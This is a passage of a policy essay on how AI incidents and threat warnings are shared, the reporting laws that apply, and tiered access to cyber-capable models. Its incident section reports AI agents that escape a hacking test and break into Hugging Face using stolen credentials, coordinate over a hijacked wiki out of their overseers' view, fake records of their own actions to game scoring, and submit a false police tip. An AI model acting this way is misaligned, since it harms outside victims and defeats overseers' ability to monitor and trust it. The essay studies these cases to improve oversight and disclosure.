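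Warnings about unreleased models fall between these cases, because they can also reveal a company's commercial plans. The safest course is to share the test and the danger it revealed, and leave out the launch date, the price and the training method. The Forum's executive director has asked Congress for clearer guidance on this. Officials could provide it without changing the law by publishing worked examples for AI, as DHS and DOJ have done for ordinary cyber threats.

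### Proposals for an AI safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people who act in a specified way. The smallest proposal for AI is to renew the 2015 act with clearer definitions. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI, and that Congress could add new kinds of attack to it or word it more generally to allow for later technology. A House bill to renew the act for ten years would make only minor changes for AI, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

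CNAS would go further and have the law explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions and groups of accounts that seem to work together. Daniel also wants the act to cover distillation, but he recommends first renewing the current text for a few years so that Congress has time to write the new definitions carefully.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, included long-term liability protection among 16 policy options in a November 2026 report. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told the GAO that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. This helps explain what holds companies back, but it doesn't show how much more they would share with better protection. A company might still withhold information to protect its reputation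 or its lead over competitors.

Privacy is one good objection to a broad safe harbour, and it was also a main concern when Congress debated the original act. CNAS thinks a decade of practice has largely answered it, and the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act. But that record mostly covers technical data such as network addresses. Signs of distillation come from what customers type and how often, so a research team that asks thousands of legitimate questions could look like it is copying a model and lose access to several companies' models at once.

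A broad safe harbour could also weaken accountability. If regulators couldn't use anything a developer had shared, a company that knew its model was dangerous might report the problem, leave it unfixed, and try to keep the report out of any case against it. Victims and journalists would find it harder to learn what the company had known. Protecting distillation reports would raise a different concern, because it would help leading developers act together against cheaper competitors.

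Congress could avoid much of this with a narrow rule that protects the act of reporting a jailbreak or a dangerous capability to CAISI or CISA, while leaving companies fully liable for harm their models cause. Regulators could still act on evidence they found elsewhere. The rule could also cover biological and chemical dangers, which an update limited to cybersecurity would leave out.

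## Does information reach those who need it when an incident happens?

Legal protection makes it safer for a company to pass on a warning, but the company must first notice the problem and decide to tell someone. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough of a public record to trace who warned whom. Outsiders misused a company's model in one, while the other two involved companies' own tests going wrong, which is harder to admit.

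### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected people using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. During an investigation of about ten days, Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

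Warning the victims first made sense, since an early announcement could have shown the attackers how much Anthropic knew. But Anthropic did not name the victims or the authorities, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular victim heard within hours or after ten days, or whether it had already noticed the intrusion.

No information-sharing body has a documented role in the case. Anthropic could have warned its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers attempts to manipulate models, but no public account shows that it did. Any warnings it sent in October would have lacked the protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which had lapsed.

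This was also an easy test of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic was reporting someone else's crime and its own success in catching it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Whom they told |
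|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No outside notice documented |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop | No outside notice documented |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of Artifactory, a software storage system used in the tests | JFrog, the maker of Artifactory |
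| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in, which had begun on 11 July, but did not know who was behind it | Law enforcement and, on 16 July, the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the breach at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which it asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to more suspicious activity by its agents | No outside notice documented |
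| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI had confirmed that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI missed its best chance to prevent the break-in, which came before anyone outside the company was involved. Its staff came across the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. An outside exchange couldn't have passed on a warning that had not yet reached the right people inside the company.

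JFrog, by contrast, heard about the flaw in its software the day after responders found the takeover. Security staff had a settled procedure for flaws in ordinary software, but none as settled for agents that were cooperating to get around their restrictions. OpenAI has since begun writing one.

After the break-in, each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server and an account that the agents had used on another service. OpenAI had the stolen credentials. The companies were in contact on 17 July but did not match these details until 20 July.

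Threat-sharing centres exist to make such matches. If Hugging Face had sent the server's name to an exchange that OpenAI was watching, OpenAI might have recognised it several days earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI might then have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents broke further into its own systems.

There is no public evidence that any exchange was involved. Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Those statements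 don't show whether CISA received technical details or passed them on. According to OpenAI (2026), the company directly notified the owners of other services where its agents had used people's accounts.

Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's role. OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its own security team had found the suspicious activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging Face published its post. The technical report partly reconciles these accounts. OpenAI's own alert exposed the agents' later activity, but the company connected that activity to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident.

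Outsiders also have little independent evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. The inquiry also left out OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

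METR's work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI remains the main source on its own response. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

OpenAI's public statement did help uncover other incidents. It prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and Anthropic found the three attacks on outside systems that it disclosed on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company has notified everyone affected.

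At least one victim therefore waited about seven months for an explanation. The delay occurred because Anthropic had not noticed the incident, and no sharing agreement could have helped until it looked. The episode also suggests that a public report can reach people a private warning would miss, including staff at a rival who do not yet know they have a problem.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

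On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there suggesting that it might have information about a case.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the records of their unsolved murder website, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic contacted the police on 7 October and published a report on this and other incidents two days later.

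The police called the behaviour "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. They also criticised Anthropic for taking months to tell them, Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip.

Fortune does not report when Anthropic discovered the tip, and the criticism depends partly on that date. If Anthropic found it in early October, it told the police quickly and its main failure was in monitoring. If it had known since August, it also delayed telling the police. The spam filter prevented any harm in this case, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope long before Anthropic warned anyone.

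Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of behaviour, including the false tip. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

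Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot ask the other organisations how long they waited. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police spoke publicly.

The warnings again went directly to those affected. The White House briefing is the only documented notice to a central body, and nothing public shows whether officials passed the information to CISA or CAISI. A sharing centre could have told the Philadelphia police little beyond what Anthropic could tell them itself. It could have been more useful to other developers, who need to know whether their own models also submit forms without permission.

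### What reporting laws require

The EU, California and New York have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. The EU's reporting duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how developers can meet that duty.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
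|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents and possible ways to correct them | "Without undue delay". The code gives five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, which involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Since 1 January 2026 |
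| New York's RAISE Act | The same critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU and California keep incident reports largely out of public view. EU officials must protect confidential information and trade secrets, and the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymous summaries. New York will probably treat reports in much the same way, because it rewrote its law to follow California's closely.

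During the espionage campaign, only the EU law was in force. Even that law may not have applied to the version of Claude involved, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There is no public record of a report to the AI Office.

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category also excludes deception during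 a test designed to bring it out.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Their reading fits the wording better. When they wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

METR answered that question two weeks after Snow's testimony. The agents had researched ways to fake the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful fakes. The fakes were aimed at the test's scoring system, so lawyers could still dispute whether the agents had deceived their developer and how much the incident increased the risk of catastrophe. But the case shows a flaw in the law, because a company may have to complete a long investigation before it knows whether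 it should have reported the incident within 15 days.

The EU's duty has a different gap because it applies only once a developer has placed a model on the market. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on a research model that it never intended to release, which the duty may not cover. The duty is more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part, although the test used a version with fewer safeguards. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office.

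OpenAI did send the EU a report about another incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay.

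The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly fell below every reporting threshold, because nobody had suffered serious harm. California's law was in force and the EU could already impose fines when Anthropic contacted the police.

Even a report that met every deadline might not have reached the victim, because these duties require developers to report incidents to public authorities but generally not to warn the organisations their models have harmed. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require such a warning. The proposed SAFE exchange would be better here because its members would have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible.

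### Candour and embarrassment

The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting duties can make companies less willing to share. These incidents suggest that openness already hurts companies, even without such a duty. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information receive more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI's disclosure led to investigations and a lawsuit, which a developer that successfully hid a similar escape would have avoided.

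METR's researchers knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. If every developer had to report, a company would lose less by being honest, because its rivals would have to disclose similar incidents.

A reporting duty could still do harm if it gave companies a reason not to look for incidents. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never checks its records may have nothing to report. Anthropic found its January incident by searching records that the law did not clearly require it to search, and a company worried about regulators might have searched fewer records.

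OpenAI wants California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These incidents include attempts to get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would be a partial solution, and would be most useful if developers also had to report what they found.

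Some evidence suggests that voluntary sharing fails when the news is embarrassing. OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after outsiders had found it, and Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That may explain some uncertainty about what to publish, but a company doesn't need a standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have taken over the site.

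Other evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials and told the public a day later. This is only moderately reassuring, because Hugging Face and the FBI were already looking for the attacker and might have identified OpenAI anyway. Anthropic's disclosures are stronger evidence of candour, because the public might never have learned of the January incident without them.

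We can't tell how typical this candour is, because incidents that companies conceal do not appear in the record. In July KQED noted that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not prove they had avoided similar incidents. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

There is a good case for requiring a short report whenever a company discovers that its model has entered or altered someone else's system without permission. The company could usually establish that fact sooner than it could prove deception or a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena suggest starting with a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with repairs, and adding the details later. The same law could require the company to notify the victim directly.

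Reporting near misses could remain voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum wants. The duty to report other incidents would need to come with a minimum level of monitoring and a way for outsiders to report incidents the developer missed. Confidential reports should not replace public ones. If OpenAI had told only a regulator about the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic might not have searched its own records that month.

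## Who takes part, who is left out and who benefits?

A few large companies take part in nearly every arrangement, but many victims of a misused or misbehaving model will be outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, so the Forum's exchange could not have warned it directly.

### Which developers are inside

The table covers the main agreements on testing and threat sharing. A dash means the published announcements and reports do not name the company. The last column relies on the AI Now Institute's list because the White House has not published its own.

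| Developer | CAISI testing | UK AISI agreement or partnership | Frontier Model Forum | White House testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | – | – | Yes | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | – | – | – |
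| Cohere | – | Yes | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft appear in every column. They get findings from government testers in two countries and warnings from each other, and they can see an unpublished framework.

The role of open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, is less clear. When Gold Eagle launched, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said it included developers of open-source models but did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Testing before release matters most for these developers because they can't repair downloaded copies.

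Chinese developers are outside all four arrangements. CAISI tests their models anyway, and members of the Forum have used its exchange to catch Chinese companies copying American models. An obvious reason to keep Chinese developers out is that a working attack sent to a Chinese company might reach the Chinese government. The exclusion still has a downside for Americans, because American businesses can download Chinese models and build products that inherit their flaws.

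A small company that builds an assistant on someone else's model needs to hear about new jailbreaks, though it doesn't need the NSA to test the assistant for advanced hacking skills. The Forum planned to share information with other frontier developers first when it expanded beyond its members, so small firms would have had to wait even if the pilot had gone ahead on time. Universities are better placed because they belong to NIST's consortium, win research grants and design some of the tests that governments use, but none of this gives them a place in the companies' threat exchange.

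### What a head start is worth

Access to a powerful model before its general release is itself a benefit. Suppose a hypothetical software maker uses a new model to search its own code and finds 300 serious flaws. It can repair five a day, so it needs 60 days. If it gets the model 60 days before attackers have one as good, it can fix all 300 flaws before they start looking. A rival with the same code quality and repair rate that gets the model on the same day as attackers starts with 300 open flaws and still has 150 after 30 days.

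Everyone who runs the first company's software benefits from its head start, as long as they install the fixes. The company also gains an advantage over its rival. It can advertise safer products, and its engineers have had two months' practice with a tool that others are only starting to learn. If it sells security services, it can build the new model into them sooner.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations a head start by sharing its Claude Mythos Preview model with them after deciding not to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model.

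Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so shared them equally. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input to the model and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

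That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because a repair to widely used software protects everybody who runs it. It also means that a rural hospital could never have qualified in its own right. Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme was far too small for the problem, and expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Glasswing's 200 or so partners would be about one in a thousand of that group.

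The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about the first month, according to Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

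Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. Those figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and fewer than half disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The figures are good evidence that the model finds flaws, but they show little about how much safer this has made anyone.

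Anthropic's own scan of open-source software is easier to check because the company keeps a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November, 217 of them with a recorded fix. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks.

The true number of fixes is probably higher than the ledger shows. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, traced 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. Anthropic has also said that it misses patches released without a public notice. Many findings are unchecked candidates that maintainers have never seen. But even if the ledger omits many fixes, most of the findings remain unrepaired.

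Having the staff to repair software flaws matters at least as much as having access to the model. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down its reporting. The two groups of flaws may differ in difficulty, but Anthropic's explanation for the gap is convincing. Businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

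Volunteers also spend time reviewing reports that turn out to be wrong. By November, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool built into a vast range of devices, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They had decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. These results come from one project, so they don't show how accurate the scanner is in general.

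In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic withheld details when reporting its results and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it could still publish how many patches each partner has made.

### OpenAI's scheme, and what the tiers allow

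OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), admits far more users than Glasswing. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September 2026. It doesn't report how many flaws they found, so readers cannot compare Daybreak's results with Glasswing's.

Daybreak has two levels. Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking patches. Red adds specialised models and permits advanced work on finding and testing attacks. A purchase does not guarantee approval. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and also its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last test gives OpenAI wide discretion, because almost any security company could claim to pass it and OpenAI does not explain how it judges this.

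In October, Anthropic moved to a similar design by merging Glasswing with a newer scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels:

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
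| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Glasswing's members went straight into the top level. Anthropic reviews every other applicant for it together with the US government.

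The companies' own tests show how much more their models will do for users at the upper access levels. Anthropic ran simulated multi-stage attacks. Its ordinary model blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and the Defense Access version blocked 46 of 50. The Red Team version blocked none and completed 34, as many as the model completed without safeguards, Todd reports. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of advanced security requests, the same model with Blue access to 2%, and the specialised model available through Red to 95%.

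These tests consist of attack techniques, so they understate how useful the lower levels are to someone who only wants to analyse a virus. But those levels are of very little use for research into how attacks work. On OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Blue does not change the safeguards.

### Researchers who work alone

Individuals can apply only for the lowest level of either scheme. There is a case for this rule, because an organisation has an address, a reputation and assets to lose, which makes it easier to check and to punish. But the people excluded from the higher levels include bug hunters and volunteer maintainers who do the same work as company staff.

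Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations, but the evidence it lists for Red Team Access suits companies' internal testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. An academic group that studies attack methods doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

Users can lose access even at the lowest level. In August 2026 OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue from some individual users. One of them described the loss in a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. The user had held access for more than a month and had not changed their subscription or account. Support staff confirmed that a technical problem had affected a limited number of people and advised the user to apply again. The new application failed, with a message that OpenAI couldn't verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible.

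The user told support that they were not asking for special treatment, since OpenAI had already approved the account once. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, staff replied that they could not restore the old result or change the new one.

OpenAI's help page supports the main points. OpenAI says it "corrected a technical issue" in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and asked some users to reapply under current rules, with no guarantee of success. It apologises and calls the problem its own error. It also tells applicants that they cannot retry verification or appeal the result.

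Neither account suggests that OpenAI was punishing critics. Going by OpenAI's wording, the fault may have let in people who didn't meet the rules, in which case some removals may have been right. OpenAI has not published how many people it removed or how many got back in. The episode shows that a researcher can lose a working tool through the company's mistake, fail a second check without learning why, and have nobody to appeal to.

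A month earlier another forum user had run into the same message. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying to OpenAI as an individual to do research outside work. The identity check succeeded but OpenAI refused access, and support had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. Two companies can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same person, with no common standard to settle which is right, though two or three complaints are too few to show how often this happens.

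Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, a modest safeguard that OpenAI could copy. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### How government helps to choose

Under section 3(b)(iii) of Executive Order 14409, developers who join the voluntary framework can work with the government to select the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered frontier models. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

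Officials can help developers choose partners. An agency may know that foreign hackers are studying a particular make of pump controller, and could suggest its manufacturer to a developer that had never heard of it. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners and doesn't require anyone to publish the partners' names. It also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that officials pass over has no claim under it. The list of approved organisations can be short. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations that the government had approved.

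### Hospitals, community banks and local utilities

Section 2(c)(iii) of the order told CISA to issue directives and guidance within 30 days to help small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The section provided no new money. A separate clause asked the White House budget office to look for existing grants, but for applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities, which a 25-bed hospital is unlikely to be doing. Such a hospital needs help using the tools.

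Most of the benefit to a small operator is indirect. A town's water utility buys its control software and usually can't rewrite it, so it depends on the supplier to find and repair flaws. Glasswing helps with this if the supplier is a partner. Someone still has to spend time installing the patch, and stopping a treatment plant to update its software may take weeks of planning.

Direct access can help with problems a supplier can't see, such as a remote login that someone left open. In August 2026, more than 100 companies and organisations signed a letter calling for tools, funding and practical help for critical infrastructure operators with small budgets (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). Many signatories sell such tools, but the need they describe is real.

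OpenAI followed a week later with a $1 billion commitment, which covers subsidised access to Daybreak, training and technical support. It starts in the United States with water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. This credit presumably costs OpenAI much less than $1 billion to provide, and it introduces thousands of possible customers to the company's tools.

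OpenAI wants users to use up the credit within six months. A local government may need that long to approve a new supplier and train its two or three technical staff, and an operator that comes to rely on the tools may have to pay for them after the credit runs out. Applicants also can't count on getting help, since applying guarantees neither funding nor access, according to OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Publishing how many flaws the operators fixed would be more useful than publishing how many credits they used, which would show how busy they were.

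In an earlier effort, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. It reports that teams checked code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked, without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI does not name any of the utilities, so the company is the only source for this account.

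Many small operators may do better to use the models through a firm that already handles their security. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme that lets approved partners build the company's models into their products and services. The operator then doesn't need its own AI specialist, but it must still be able to pay for the service.

### What happened to the states' sharing centre

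The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, sends threat intelligence to thousands of state and local public bodies, including schools, public hospitals and police forces, and helps them respond to attacks. For years CISA paid for much of this work, but the federal agreement ended on 30 September 2025, and MS-ISAC now charges its members for services that many had received free.

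Fees are hardest to afford for the places that most need help. A state government can pay for a subscription, but a small town may drop out, and the centre then loses the town's money and its reports of attacks. CISA still offers some services directly, with a much smaller staff than before.

On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security and OpenAI announced a pilot for state, local, tribal and territorial governments and infrastructure operators. Participants will use OpenAI's models to find flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. They will also get training and help with repairs. The Center for Internet Security (2026) plans to include organisations of different sizes and skill levels, and to publish guidance and lessons for others.

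The mix of participants is the best feature of the design, because a small county could learn very little from a pilot limited to well-staffed state agencies. Neither organisation has announced how many participants there will be or when the pilot ends, or named a comparison group. They could easily add one by recording how long similar towns outside the pilot take to fix serious flaws.

The pilot can't replace the lost funding, because it supports one kind of work for an initial group, while the centre sends its members warnings every day. The federal grant came from an agency with a legal duty to protect public systems, whereas OpenAI funds the pilot and can end its support whenever its priorities change.

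### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that develops frontier models, so their governments have no domestic developer to sign a testing agreement with. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes gives some of these countries a way to take part. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

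Members develop common test methods and have run joint tests in several languages. A country without a frontier developer can contribute much to this work, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. But membership does not oblige any company to give access to an unreleased model. Britain gets that access through its own agreements, and even Britain did not get it for Claude Mythos 5.1. Kenya was the only African founding member, and Latin America had none.

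The companies' schemes reach some other countries. Glasswing's second group of partners came from more than 15, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly negotiating terms for access in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to protect civilian systems. Ukraine's national response team had dealt with nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. But Ukraine has a close relationship with Washington, and a poorer country with weaker ties may have to wait for a general release.

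All this access depends on the American government as well as on the companies. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the only practical way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone. A foreign hospital or power company that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have lost it that evening over a dispute it had no part in. Foreign governments have good reason to maintain an alternative, and for some the most reliable one will be a Chinese model they can download and keep.

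China is absent from the network and from the companies' exchanges, so contact runs between governments. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. If, for example, an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese hospital and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack, a quick and credible explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation. The channel would do less for everyday safety, because engineers at DeepSeek wouldn't learn how to block a new jailbreak unless someone passed the information on to them. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, which American lawmakers and companies have not managed among themselves.

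### The case for small groups

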